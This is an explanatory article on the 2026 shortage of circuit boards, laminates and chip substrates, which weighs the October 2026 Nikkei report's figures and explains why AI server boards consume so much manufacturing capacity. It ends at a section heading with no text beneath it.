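# The 2026 Circuit Board and Substrate Shortage and Its Effect on PC Makers

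## Circuit boards and chip substrates, and where they sit in a PC

In late October 2026, the business newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that demand for AI hardware was leaving PC makers short of printed circuit boards (PCBs) for their 2027 products. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* names HP and Dell among those PC makers. An unnamed executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei that the company was "still struggling to secure enough PCB supplies" even though PC shipments could fall again in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers*.

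A printed circuit board (PCB) is a layered sheet of glass fabric, resin and copper that holds a device's components and connects them. The copper is the wiring; the glass and resin keep the wires apart and the sheet stiff. A package substrate is a much smaller and finer board inside a chip's package, where it connects the chip to the circuit board underneath. Some companies make both, and market statistics usually count substrates as one kind of circuit board. In a draft prospectus on HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, a large Chinese maker of server boards puts worldwide board sales at $85.2 billion in 2025, and $14.9 billion of that is substrates. (A consultancy that the company paid compiled the figures, which is normal in such filings. The proportions probably deserve more trust than the growth forecasts.)

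### From glass yarn to a finished board

The supply chain starts with glass makers, who draw glass into fine yarn that weavers turn into thin cloth. A laminate maker then soaks the cloth in resin and cures it only partway, so that the sheet is dry enough to handle but still softens and sticks when heated. This half-cured sheet is called prepreg, short for "pre-impregnated". To make copper-clad laminate, the main raw material of a circuit board, the same factory stacks sheets of prepreg, lays copper foil on the outer faces and hot-presses the stack until the resin hardens permanently. A circuit board needs both prepreg and laminate.

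The standard grade of laminate is FR-4, a woven glass cloth in flame-retardant epoxy resin. The designation dates from 1968, and Liao (2026) points out in *The AI-Driven High-End PCB Supercycle* that the material is still good enough for most consumer electronics. AI servers and network equipment need low-loss laminate, which weakens fast signals less but costs more.

To make a four-layer board, for example, a factory starts with a sheet of laminate that has copper on both faces. The layer count includes only copper layers. The factory covers the copper with a protective mask in the shape of the wiring and etches away the exposed copper. This leaves two layers of wiring, which a machine inspects immediately because nobody can repair them once they are inside the board. The factory then adds prepreg and a sheet of copper foil to each side and presses the stack under heat. The prepreg softens,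 flows into the gaps and sets, bonding the stack into a solid piece with four layers of copper.

To connect these layers, drilling machines bore holes through the board with tungsten carbide bits, because glass cloth quickly blunts ordinary steel. A chemical bath removes the resin that the hot drill smeared over the hole walls, and a plating line deposits copper inside each hole to make a vertical wire, called a via. The factory then etches the outer layers, adds the (usually green) coating that keeps solder off the wiring, finishes the exposed contacts and tests the board. A ten-layer board goes through the same steps but starts from four etched sheets of laminate instead of one, with prepreg between them.

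Thin devices often need denser boards, known as high-density interconnect (HDI) boards. These have tiny holes that link only some of the layers, so a connection between two neighbouring layers does not take up room on the others. Drill bits wear out and snap too often on holes narrower than about 0.08 millimetres, so the factory has to use lasers for them. It also has to build the board in stages, pressing, drilling and plating it again at each one.

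After this process, the board is still bare. Another company usually places the chips and connectors on it and solders them down. The shortage Nikkei reported is of bare boards.

### How a package substrate differs

The contacts on a processor chip are much smaller and closer together than an ordinary circuit board can match. The substrate sits between the chip and the board and spreads the connections out, from fine bumps under the chip to larger solder balls that fit the main board.

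The core at the centre of a chip substrate resembles a small circuit board, made of glass cloth, resin and copper, with drilled and plated holes. On both sides of the core, the manufacturer adds layers of Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), an insulating film 10 to 100 micrometres thick. The thickest is about as thick as office paper. For each layer, the manufacturer presses on the film, burns tiny holes through it with a laser, cleans the holes, plates them with copper and forms the wiring on top before adding the next layer. The Polymer Innovation Blog describes a simple example with a four-layer core and one ABF layer on each side, and another with four build-up layers on each side.

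The film contains no glass cloth, which makes laser drilling easier but means the core must provide most of the stiffness. High-end substrates therefore use T-glass in the core, a cloth that expands very little when heated. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) names the Japanese company Nittobo as in effect the only qualified supplier of the best grade. A packaging company then solders the chip face down onto the finished substrate. The package goes to the company that assembles the PC's main board, where it is attached to the board by solder balls on its underside.

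Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for seasoning, had been looking for uses for the by-products of its umami business since the 1970s. According to its own *Sprinting a marathon*, a processor maker approached it in 1996 wanting an insulating film. Until then, board makers had used an ink, which was slow to apply and dry and attracted impurities. Wu and Mochizuki (2021), in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%*, credit Intel with pioneering ABF substrates in the late 1990s, and processors for PCs and servers were the first chips to use them.

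The choice of substrate material depends mostly on how many wires have to leave the chip. A processor has many connections for data and power, so it needs a substrate with several layers of very fine wiring and many small, reliable holes between them, which ABF suits. A memory chip has far fewer connections and can use a simpler substrate based on BT resin (bismaleimide triazine). A Chinese substrate maker's draft prospectus on HKEX lists ABF as the main material for processors and graphics chips, and BT for memory chips, where the substrate should be thin, quick to produce and fairly cheap.

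ABF and BT substrates overlap in both use and material. Phone processors mostly use BT, and the four-layer core in the simple ABF example above is made of BT epoxy, so "ABF substrate" describes only the build-up layers. The two markets are about the same size. The Taiwan Printed Circuit Association and the research institute ITRI put 2025 sales at $7.72 billion for ABF substrates and $7.03 billion for BT, in figures published by I-Connect007 in 2026. In 2021, ABF substrate prices ranged from about 50 cents to over $20 for a premium server processor, according to Wu and Mochizuki.

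### One laptop, taken apart

The largest circuit board in a laptop is the main board. The processor package, which contains an ABF substrate, is soldered to it. If the laptop has a separate graphics chip, that chip has its own ABF substrate nearby. The memory packages, each typically built on a BT substrate, sit either directly on the main board or on a plug-in module, which is itself a small circuit board. Storage is usually another plug-in card that holds flash memory packages and a controller chip.

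A laptop also contains smaller boards that specification sheets do not mention. The wireless card is one, and the battery pack and touchpad each have their own. Many laptops put some of the ports on a separate board along one edge. Flexible circuits, which are bendable boards made on plastic film, connect parts that move or do not fit flat. In HKEX's *Industry Overview*, a Chinese maker of these circuits describes them as the mainstream way to connect displays and cameras in phones and tablets, and a laptop needs a similar connection across its hinge.

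All of these have to arrive before the laptop can ship, but the PC maker does not buy all of them. HP or its assembler orders the main board, Intel or AMD orders the processor's substrate, and the memory manufacturer orders the one under the memory chip. If substrates run short, HP faces a processor shortage and has no substrate order of its own to expedite. This happened in 2021, when Intel warned that shortages of substrates and other components would reduce its PC chip revenue from one quarter to the next. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company was investing its own money in substrate capacity.

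Layer count is a rough guide to how hard a board is to make. Solid figures for PCs are scarce because market data tend to group boards by layer count or by use, but seldom by both. As a rule of thumb, a desktop main board has four to eight layers. A laptop board often has eight to twelve because it must fit similar wiring into much less space. Boards for ordinary servers generally have ten to twenty.

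According to the server-board maker's prospectus, boards with up to eight layers accounted for 50.6% of the wider market's revenue from multilayer boards in 2025, and those with 10 to 20 layers accounted for 34.6%. Boards with 22 or more layers, which go mainly into AI servers and fast network switches, made up the other 14.8%. Suppliers like to describe themselves with the phrase "high-layer-count", but they define it differently. This company applies it to boards with 22 or more layers in its market rankings, while another Chinese board maker, in a prospectus also on HKEX, starts at eight layers, which would include the boards in plenty of laptops.

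### Who makes what, and where

HP and Dell sell PCs under their own names and decide what goes into them, but contract manufacturers do much of the assembly. The important ones for notebooks are Taiwanese. Borecraft's *Memory crunch is breaking notebook seasonality* lists Compal, Inventec, Wistron and Quanta, all of which were also expanding their AI server business in 2026. Contract manufacturers buy bare boards from board makers, which buy laminate and prepreg from laminate makers, which buy cloth from glass companies. A PC brand is thus four purchases away from the glass and may have no dealings with the company whose product is scarce.

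More than 2,500 companies can mass-produce circuit boards, according to the server-board maker's prospectus, and the ten largest share 38.2% of sales. The largest by revenue is Zhen Ding of Taiwan. Most of the factories are in mainland China, which produced 56% of the world's boards by value in 2024, according to estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan in a smaller Chinese board maker's prospectus on HKEX. By the same estimates, Taiwan produced about 12%, South Korea 9%, Japan 8%, the United States just under 5% and Europe 2%. Liao puts the Chinese share at roughly 60% by 2026.

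Some board production is moving to Thailand. *Thailand carves out a less-glamorous AI niche*, a 2025 Nikkei Asia article published by KrASIA, reports that nearly 60 Chinese and Taiwanese board makers had set up there in less than three years, partly because customers such as HP and Dell wanted suppliers outside China. Their boards go to Vietnam, India and elsewhere for assembly. But several of the companies told Nikkei they still had to import most of their equipment and materials, so a board from Thailand can depend on the same laminate and glass as a board from Guangdong.

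Substrates come from fewer places. By the Taiwan association's count, Taiwanese companies had 35.6% of the world market in 2025, South Korean companies 27.9% and Japanese companies 22.7%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the Frost & Sullivan estimates, because the association counts by company headquarters and Frost & Sullivan by production location. Taiwan is strongest in ABF, with 41.3%, and its main producers are Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. Ibiden is a major Japanese producer. South Korea, which has a large memory industry, leads in BT with 36.4%.

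Further up the supply chain, China has large laminate makers of its own, such as Shengyi Technology. In specialty glass, however, Liao describes Japan as having a near-monopoly, although Chinese companies are trying to enter the market.

### Lead time and allocation

Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. It includes the hours a board spends in the press and under the drill, the wait for materials and, above all, the wait for a turn on the production line. When lead time grows quickly, the queue has usually got longer, while the work itself takes about as long as before. Tom's Hardware's *PC makers report surging prices across different components* quotes Natarajan Ramachandran, a director at the chipmaker Broadcom, who told Nikkei in 2026 that lead times for circuit boards had gone from six weeks to six months. A PC maker can see how a new laptop sells before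 ordering more boards if they arrive in six weeks, but if they take six months it has to guess how many it will need.

Under allocation, a supplier that cannot meet demand divides its output among its customers and tells each one how much it will get. A customer on allocation cannot make up the shortfall by waiting longer, and often cannot switch to another supplier. According to the substrate maker's prospectus, customers typically take two years to test and approve a new substrate supplier, and two to four years for processors and graphics chips.

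The previous substrate shortage illustrates both terms. In September 2021, Wu and Mochizuki reported that a lack of substrates was extending Broadcom's lead time for its main router chips from 63 weeks to 70. Makers of car chips were struggling to get priority because they had less bargaining power than companies like Intel. That July, Unimicron had said it had already allocated most of its ABF capacity up to 2025, and people familiar with the matter expected supply to stay tight until at least 2025. Worldwide substrate sales fell by 28.2% in 2023, when customers had excess stock and the chip industry was in a downturn.

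## What the October 2026 report said, and how well its figures hold up

Many readers learned of Nikkei's article through summaries, which disagree about who said what. The account below relies on them. Tom's Hardware published one on 29 October. The most detailed, Sina's *电脑涨价原因+1！AI疯狂吞噬PCB产能* (2026), appeared a day later. Its title means roughly "One more reason for higher PC prices: AI is devouring circuit board capacity". Sina, a Chinese portal, took the article from the technology site Kuai Keji. The article does not mention Nikkei, but its claims match. A Hungarian site ran two short versions, and TechRadar followed on 12 November, working from a summary by the hardware site Guru3D.

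### Who said what

Where the summaries conflict, this list follows Sina and TechRadar, which agree on the claims they share:

- An executive at an American PC maker said the company was struggling to get enough boards.
- A board maker said lead times had doubled on many of its products and that some orders would take 30 months.
- Another board maker said it would not fill an order placed now until late 2028.
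- A Taiwanese PC maker said the cost of copper-clad laminate had gone up at least twelvefold since July.
- One of the world's leading laminate suppliers said it had orders through 2030, despite a plan to triple its capacity by 2028.

The summaries omit the names of all these people and companies. Two of the five buy boards and three sell boards or laminate, so most of the alarming figures on wait times come from companies that can charge more when customers expect to wait.

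It is unclear whether Nikkei itself named HP and Dell. TechRadar names them but credits Guru3D's summary, so its account is third-hand. Sina mentions neither company. An earlier Nikkei report did name both, but it was about processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *PC makers face shortages of Intel and AMD CPUs*, HP and Dell were receiving fewer than they needed. Somebody may have carried the names over from that story. They are also the obvious guesses for "an American PC maker", and either could well be the executive's employer. The firm part of the claim is only that one American PC maker is short of boards.

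### The twelvefold rise

The twelvefold figure refers to copper-clad laminate, although some coverage is unclear about this. HardverFokusz.hu's *2030-ig tarthat a globális PCB-hiány* (2026) ("The global PCB shortage could last until 2030") agrees with Sina on the material but attributes the figure to Taiwanese manufacturers in general. Two days later, HardverFokusz.hu's *Válság a nyomtatott áramkörök piacán az AI miatt* (2026) ("Crisis in the circuit board market because of AI") referred only to "some costs" rising twelvefold. The Tom's Hardware headline, "material costs surge 12x", suggests that everything in a board went up by that much.

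A twelvefold rise in the market price of laminate between the start of July and the end of October is very hard to believe, because the price would have to rise by about 86% every month. Suppliers have announced much smaller increases. *Kingboard Laminates raises prices again as CCL shortages deepen* (Wang, 2026) reports that Kingboard, a leading Chinese laminate maker, raised the price of FR-4 laminate by 10% at the end of August and that of prepreg by 10% or 20%, depending on the thickness of the cloth. It was not Kingboard's first increase, and Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026) describes prices still rising every month in November. But four monthly rises of 10% compound to 46%, and four of 20% would only about double the price.

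For comparison, the average import price of laminate in South Korean customs data reached a record $20,728 a ton in March 2026, up 74.5% in a year, according to a newspaper report relayed by TrendForce, a market research company. That figure predates July and combines all grades, so it cannot disprove the claim, but it does show how large a severe price rise in this market was a few months earlier.

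The Taiwanese PC maker may have been describing something narrower, such as an emergency purchase of one scarce grade. Tstronic's *The AI revolution and PCB availability*, a supplier's guide for electronics buyers, estimates that an ultra-low-loss laminate costs 5 to 20 times as much as a heat-resistant FR-4. A buyer forced to switch from FR-4 to the more expensive laminate could therefore pay twelve times as much, even if neither material's price had risen that far.

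In English, "up 12 times since July" could also mean that costs rose on twelve occasions, rather than multiplied by twelve. Twelve rises of 10% would roughly triple a price, and TechRadar, which leaves out the twelvefold claim, does mention "a tripled laminate bill". This reading is a guess, and both the Chinese and the Hungarian summaries give the figure as a twelvefold increase. Either way, the figure is one buyer's statement about its own costs, which makes it unsuitable as a price index.

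### Orders through 2030

The 2030 claim is easier to believe, but it comes from only one laminate supplier. The Tom's Hardware headline turned it into "order books full until 2030", and the Hungarian headline turned it into a forecast for the whole circuit board market.

TechRadar points out that an order book is not a delivery schedule. A supplier can have orders for 2030 because a few large customers have reserved volumes several years ahead, even if it still has free production slots before then and a new customer would not have to wait until 2031. Customers can also cancel or reduce orders, depending on the contract. In a shortage they tend to order early and in bulk, which lengthens the order book even if nobody needs more boards. According to the report that TrendForce relayed, a board maker in Seoul placed advance orders worth 10 billion won with two Taiwanese laminate makers, more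 than five times what it normally uses in a month.

The supplier also benefits if customers believe the claim. TechRadar compares this to the memory market, where Acer's Jason Chen accused manufacturers of hyping talk of a shortage until 2030 to protect their margins. The plan to triple capacity is somewhat better evidence, because a company that builds factories on a false forecast loses its own money. But it is still a plan, and while it suggests the supplier expects strong demand for years, it does not show how much of that demand will go unmet.

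### The 30 months

Reports present the 30-month figure in at least four ways. TechRadar and Sina both attribute it to a board maker talking about some of its orders. HardverFokusz.hu, in its first summary, attributed both the figure and the late-2028 date to the American PC executive. The Russian site 3DNews applied it to production equipment. Then *AI Server Demand Stretches PCB Lead Times to 30 Months* (Hart, 2026) credited it to the Global Electronics Association, an industry body that had issued an alert about the shortage on 18 November. Hart's wording, "30 months for some orders", is so close to the coverage of Nikkei that this is probably the same claim attributed to a different source, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

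The equipment version would be an understandable mistake. A week before Nikkei's report, according to TechRadar, Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, gave the same figure for machines, saying at a Taipei trade show that some of the most important ones now took 30 months to arrive. 3DNews may have confused the two statements, or the board maker may have meant equipment, with the distinction lost between the interview and the summaries.

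Both statements could also be true. If a board factory is full and can take a large new order only by adding drilling machines, and those machines take 30 months to arrive, it cannot deliver the boards any sooner. Nikkei more likely printed the board version, since TechRadar and Sina agree on it and apparently worked from different texts.

Thirty months from late October 2026 is late April 2029, while the other board maker's "late 2028" is only about two years away, so the two statements describe different waits at different companies. HardverFokusz.hu treats them as the same wait, but an order with a 30-month lead time would have to have been placed by about the end of June 2026 to arrive by the end of 2028.

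"Doubled" and "30 months" cannot describe the same boards either, unless those boards already took 15 months. According to the Broadcom director, the normal wait for a board was about six weeks, which doubles to three months. So the supplier was describing a moderately longer wait for a large group of products and an extreme wait for a few orders. TechRadar is right that the 30-month figure is not an industry average.

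The PC executive's complaint also suggests that PC makers can still get some boards within months. If every new board order took two years or more, a company ordering in late October 2026 would get nothing for its 2027 products, and "struggling to secure enough" would be an odd way to describe that.

### Other lead times from 2026

Several people in the industry gave lead times earlier in the year, but they were not all measuring the same thing.

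In March, the German board maker ILFA said that large suppliers were taking about four weeks to deliver FR-4 laminate, up from a few days. For advanced laminates the wait was up to 140 days, according to Evertiq's *PCB lead times extend as material shortages and AI demand strain supply* (2026). These are waits for raw material, before the factory starts on a board. Further up the supply chain, Liao reports that lead times for epoxy resin rose from about three weeks to 15.

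The Broadcom director's figure, a rise from six weeks to six months, is for boards, and TechRadar dates it to April. Broadcom sells chips for network equipment and AI systems, so these boards are probably among the harder ones to make. ILFA's numbers help to explain the rise. If a factory has no laminate in stock and orders it only when the customer orders the board, the wait for laminate is added to the time needed to make the board. Adding 140 days, or 20 weeks, to the old six weeks gives 26 weeks, or six months. The same sum for FR-4 gives about ten weeks. This is only a rough check, because factories hold some stock and have longer queues than before, but it shows how a shortage of one material can produce a wait of six months for some boards and ten weeks for others. Tstronic gives almost the same split, with six months for projects on ultra-low-loss laminate and 6 to 10 weeks for those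 on heat-resistant FR-4.

In June, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported board lead times of over 20 weeks (Wang, 2026, *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks*). By 20 July, it was treating long waits as permanent, judging by the headline of another article (Wang, 2026, *AI boom pushes PCB, passive component lead times into a new normal*).

The closest match for Nikkei's longest waits came later that month from Didrik Bech, a board member of the circuit board supplier Confidee. In Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026), Bech described a large Chinese maker of AI boards that could not deliver before 2028 on orders placed after 10 July, a minimum wait of almost 18 months. The cut-off applies to one factory that specialises in AI work, and Confidee has some interest in persuading customers to order early because it sells boards. Even so,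 Bech's account makes the late-2028 claim from October much less surprising. If factories of this kind kept taking orders faster than they could fill them, waits could be expected to grow to roughly the figure of about two years that a second anonymous supplier quoted three and a half months later.

The most recent figure is much lower, even though it comes from an alert meant to warn about the shortage, the Global Electronics Association's *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (18 November 2026). As summarised in HardverFokusz.hu's *2028-ig tarthat a globális áramkörhiány* (2026) ("The global circuit shortage could last until 2028"), the association finds that lead times for multilayer boards can now reach 16 to 20 weeks (four or five months).

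Reading these figures as a trend would be a mistake. A change from over 20 weeks in June to 16 to 20 weeks in November would mean that waits had got shorter, which contradicts everything else the industry was reporting. The figures from ILFA, Broadcom and Liao are better evidence of change, because each compares the same product before and after.

### How such different figures can all be true

Part of the explanation is that laminate and circuit boards are different products, as are AI server boards and laptop boards. But two customers can also get very different answers from the same factory about the same product.

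A hypothetical factory makes 1,000 boards a month and has promised 900 of them to large customers until the end of the decade. A large customer receives each monthly order after, say, 16 weeks, as its contract provides. A small company that wants 100 boards can get them from next month's spare output. A newcomer that wants 3,000 boards can get only 100 a month, so its full order takes 30 months. All three lead times are correct, but the newcomer's is the one that gets into headlines, and it depends at least as much on the size of the order as on the state of the factory.

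A supplier may also quote a very long lead time as a polite way to refuse an order. If it would rather keep its capacity for better-paying work, it can name a date in 2029 and wait for the customer to go elsewhere. The summaries don't show whether any supplier was doing this in October.

The association's order data suggest how quickly the ordinary queue has been growing. According to HardverFokusz.hu, board orders up to September were 56.1% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only 13.3% higher. If orders and shipments were in balance the year before, factories were taking in about 38% more work than they sent out. Over nine months, that adds a backlog of a little over three months' production. Put on top of a normal wait of six weeks, it gives between four and five months, which is very close to the association's 16 to 20 weeks and a long way from 30 months. (Some of those orders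 are probably duplicates, so the real backlog may be smaller.)

For an ordinary PC board, then, a wait of a few months is a much better guess than two years or more. The wait may get longer, though. These boards use standard FR-4, and Evertiq reported in its late-November update that supplies of it had also come under pressure as laminate makers kept moving capacity to the low-loss grades that AI hardware needs.

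## Why AI servers use so much circuit board capacity

Boards for AI servers are made in the same steps as boards for laptops, but they are bigger, have several times as many layers and carry signals and currents that ordinary boards could not handle. In its November alert, the Global Electronics Association compared about 12 layers in a typical board with 40 to 60 or more in boards for AI servers, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). Twelve is high for a typical board, since laptop boards usually have 12 layers at most, and only the most difficult boards in an AI server have 40 or more.

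### Fast signals, high power and large boards

In an Nvidia AI server, dozens of graphics processors (GPUs) work on the same problem and constantly exchange data. The insulation around a wire absorbs part of every signal, and more at higher frequencies. *AI Server PCB*, an unsigned primer for investors, puts the loss factor at 28 gigahertz at about 0.02 for FR-4 and below 0.002 for the laminates in AI servers. By the standard formula for this kind of loss, a signal that crosses 50 centimetres of FR-4 keeps about 1/250,000 of its power, compared with about a third on the better laminate. These figures exclude losses in the copper. At 28 gigahertz the current flows in the outer 0.4 micrometres of the wire, so a rough surface weakens the signal, and these boards need unusually smooth copper foil.

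Fast signals also require more layers. Each signal usually travels on a pair of wires that must be spaced apart from other pairs, so a layer fills up quickly. Signals on neighbouring layers would also interfere with each other, so designers generally put a sheet of grounded copper between them. Each extra layer of fast wiring therefore often adds two layers of copper to the board.

Supplying power to the chips also takes up board capacity. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, a model of the parts in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, lists each Rubin GPU at 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the operating mode. Electricity enters the tray at about 50 volts, and converters lower it to 12 volts and then to about one volt. At one volt, a chip using 2,000 watts draws 2,000 amps. A square of ordinary copper layer, 35 micrometres thick, has a resistance of about half a milliohm from one edge to the other,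 so 2,000 amps flowing across it would lose the entire volt. Designers therefore put the last converters right beside the chip and spread the current over several layers in parallel. I-Connect007's *Inside the AI Hardware Boom* describes AI main boards with 20 to 30 conventional layers in the core, largely for distributing power, and finer wiring outside them.

AI server boards are large partly because the chips and their converters take up a lot of room, and partly because Nvidia is replacing cables with boards. The Vera Rubin tray has a midplane, a circuit board across its middle with connectors on both sides. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* explains that the midplane makes the tray more rugged and easier to assemble. Replacing cables this way also shifts demand from cable makers to circuit board makers.

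### Nvidia's current and coming systems

AI boards had 24 to 28 layers in 2025 and will have more than 40 in 2027, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis that *AI Server PCB* cites at second hand. For the Vera Rubin generation, which falls between those years, TrendForce (2025) lists 24 layers for the switch tray, which connects the GPUs to one another, and "up to 104" for the midplane and some smaller boards. A later compilation of cost estimates, *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026) (roughly, "The Vera Rubin rack's parts costs and who builds it"), lists 44 layers for the midplane. This is the safer number because TrendForce published its figure before production and applied it to several boards at once. *China’s AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that layer counts are heading towards 78 for Rubin Ultra, the generation after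 Vera Rubin.

A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis counts 36 main boards, each with two GPUs and a processor, and the cost compilation adds 72 network boards. If each of the 18 compute trays also has one midplane, the rack has 126 boards, not counting those in the switch trays and power equipment.

The design that TrendForce calls cableless has no cables inside the trays, but SemiAnalysis lists cabling among the parts that link the GPUs across the rack. Goldman Sachs expects a large board called a backplane to start replacing those cables in the second half of 2027. The backplane would account for $781 to $1,563 of board per GPU, compared with $171 to $256 for the midplane, so the bigger jump in demand may be still to come.

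### How much glass cloth a board needs

A rough formula shows how size and layer count combine:

$$\text{glass fabric} \approx \frac{\text{board area} \times (\text{copper layers} - 1) \times \text{plies per gap}}{\text{yield}}$$

A board with 12 copper layers has 11 gaps between them, which is why the formula subtracts one. Each gap contains one or more plies, or sheets of glass cloth. Yield is the share of boards that pass inspection, so a factory that scraps one board in three has to start three boards for every two it ships.

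In an invented example, a laptop board has 12 layers and an area of 0.03 square metres, and a server board has 48 layers and an area of 0.25 square metres (50 by 50 centimetres). If each gap between layers takes one ply of insulation and nothing is scrapped, the laptop board needs 0.03 × 11 = 0.33 square metres of insulation and the server board needs 0.25 × 47 = 11.75 square metres, about 36 times as much. Size contributes more than layer count to the difference, because the server board is 8.3 times as large and has 4.3 times as many gaps.

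This is why counting boards understates how much AI takes from the supply chain. AI servers account for a larger share of laminate glass and copper use than of boards sold, according to I-Connect007 Magazine. The example compares single boards, though, and they use different cloth. Vera Rubin's midplane uses quartz cloth, according to TrendForce, while a laptop board uses ordinary glass.

### Pressing, drilling and scrap

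AI boards also occupy the machines for longer. Many of them are high-density boards, which factories build in stages. For a board with the structure "4+N+4", the factory presses a core of N layers, then adds four layers to each side, one pair at a time. That takes five rounds in the press, compared with one for a simple multilayer board. According to the Goldman Sachs analysis, AI boards are moving from 4+N+4 to 6+N+6, which takes seven rounds. The material shrinks and shifts slightly each time it is heated, but the next holes still have to hit small copper targets inside the board.

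Drilling is also slow. A factory can drill a stack of several thin boards in one pass, but AI server boards can be more than 8 millimetres thick (Brown, 2026, *AI's Hidden Bottleneck*), so factories normally have to drill them one at a time. *AI Server PCB* estimates that each panel, the large sheet from which a factory cuts finished boards, has 30,000 to 50,000 mechanically drilled holes.

Stokel-Walker reports that the drill bits also wear out about 10 times faster than normal in the denser laminates, so drilling the same number of holes takes about 10 times as many bits. Tool makers are working on this. Wang (2026) reports in *Advanced PCB drilling faces growing demand from AI and high-speed applications* that Topoint, a drilling company, showed tools for quartz cloth at an October trade show and laid out plans to expand in Taiwan and China.

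After drilling, the factory has to plate copper evenly down the whole hole, which gets harder as the hole gets deeper and narrower. *AI Server PCB* puts the mainstream limit at a depth of about 10 times the diameter, and the level for boards with many layers at 20 times. In a board 8 millimetres thick, a mainstream factory can therefore make holes no narrower than 0.8 millimetres, and an advanced one no narrower than 0.4. Wider holes leave less room for wiring, so the designer may need even more layers.

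Many of the holes must be drilled twice. A plated hole runs through the entire board, but a signal may leave it partway down, and the unused copper below that point reflects part of the signal back. In low-loss laminate, a leftover piece 1.5 millimetres long can largely cancel a signal at around 28 gigahertz. The factory removes the unused copper by back-drilling, which means drilling from the other side with a slightly wider bit and stopping just short of the layer that carries the signal. DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器用PCB規格升級 帶動高階背鑽機需求爆發* (2026) ("Better boards for AI servers set off demand for high-end back-drilling machines") reports a surge in demand for the equipment.

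Every extra step is another chance to ruin the board, and later defects waste more work. If the factory catches a bad layer before pressing, it loses one etched sheet, but a badly plated hole at the end can waste all 48 layers and weeks of machine time.

According to the Goldman Sachs analysis, the industry's yield falls from about 73% to about 62% as boards go from 24–28 layers to more than 40. These numbers reached *AI Server PCB* through a newsletter's summary, so they deserve some caution, but they do fit together. If each layer independently brings a 1.2% risk of ruining the board, 26 layers give a yield of 73% and 40 layers give 62%. The same risk gives 87% for a 12-layer board and 56% for a 48-layer one. With those yields in the formula, the invented server board needs about 55 times as much glass cloth as the laptop board, up from 36. (Real yields also depend on board size, which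 this simple calculation ignores.)

### Why factories for simple boards cannot help

A factory that makes six-layer boards may have idle presses and drills and still be unable to make boards for AI servers. It would need back-drilling machines, plating lines that can handle deep holes and equipment that lines up dozens of layers. Unimicron's chairman said in October that some of the important machines take 30 months to arrive. The factory would then have to learn the process, scrapping expensive laminate as it did so. *AI Server PCB* puts new entrants' yields at 40 to 60%. Customers also have to test and approve the boards, and approving a new grade of laminate alone takes 12 to 18 months by the primer's estimate.

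Victory Giant, a Chinese supplier to Nvidia, set up a division for high-density boards in 2019, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese circuit board supplier Victory Giant jumps Hong Kong share debut*. Five years later it was still seventh in the world in boards for AI and high-performance computing, with 1.7% of the market. In the first half of 2025 it was first, with 13.8%. A company that starts today could be faster, since it can hire people who have already done this work, but it is unlikely to be ready for the 2027 products.

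A factory equipped to make 40-layer circuit boards can also make ten-layer ones, so AI orders can displace simpler boards there. Spare capacity at factories that can make only simpler boards does little to help AI customers.

### "Ten times", "sixty times"

Articles about the shortage often say that an AI server uses many times more circuit board than an ordinary one, with figures ranging from about 10 to 60 times. Hart says AI servers use 10 to 15 times more board material than conventional ones. Brown says they use 50 to 60 times more "printed circuit board content", which could mean dollars, square metres or kilograms. Neither article gives a source or a calculation, so both figures are best ignored. The 36 and 55 in the example above do not support Brown's figure, because they compare a server board with a laptop board, while Brown compares AI servers with conventional ones.

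If one rack of Nvidia's GB200, the generation before Vera Rubin, contains 126 boards of a generous quarter of a square metre each, it uses about 32 square metres of board. At 30 square centimetres of main board per phone, that is enough for around 10,000 phones, which a very large factory can make in a day. *AI Server PCB* therefore cannot be right that one rack uses more advanced board than a smartphone factory does in a year.

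The claims with a clearer meaning are smaller:

- Layers: Würth Elektronik's *AI boom intensifies PCB material shortages* gives AI server boards three to five times as many layers as conventional designs. Starting from 12, that is 36 to 60, close to the association's range.
- Value: TrendForce estimates that the boards in a Vera Rubin server are worth more than twice as much as those in the previous generation. This compares one AI server with another, and some of the increase comes from more expensive laminate, so it does not mean twice as much glass.

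Tstronic also uses "three to five times", but for material rather than layers. By the formula, material rises roughly in line with layers if board size and yield stay the same. Tstronic does not say whether it assumes this, and it may have just applied the figure for layers to material. That leaves no reliable published figure for how much more board material an AI server uses than an ordinary server.

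### The money behind the orders

Most of these servers go to hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. EMSNOW's *AI Buildout Reshapes the Electronics Supply Chain* lists what the four big American hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026: about $200 billion at Amazon, $175–185 billion at Alphabet, $115–145 billion at Meta and $120–190 billion at Microsoft. Microsoft's range is wide because its financial year differs from the calendar year. EMSNOW gives the total as $700–725 billion, but these figures add up to $610–720 billion, which is 49–76% more than the 2025 total of about $410 billion.

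Only part of this spending goes to servers, since the same budgets pay for land, buildings and power, and boards are a small part of a server's cost. Even so, the sums are large for the board industry, whose worldwide sales, including substrates, were $85.2 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs projected that the market for AI server boards would grow from about $3 billion in 2024 to over $25 billion by 2027 (I-Connect007 Magazine, 2026). QYR Research, which the same magazine quoted two months later, put the market at $7.5 billion in 2024 and projected only $11.3 billion by 2031. The two firms probably define the market differently, but QYR's growth rate of 6.8% a year is hard to reconcile with customers raising their spending by at least half in 2026 alone.

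These customers can also afford to pay much more for boards. According to the Chinese cost compilation, the parts of a Vera Rubin rack cost about $7.8 million, up from $4 million for a GB200 rack, and the new midplanes account for $27,000 of the $7.8 million. Doubling the price of the midplanes would raise the rack's cost by about a third of one percent.

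## How the shortage reaches ordinary PC boards

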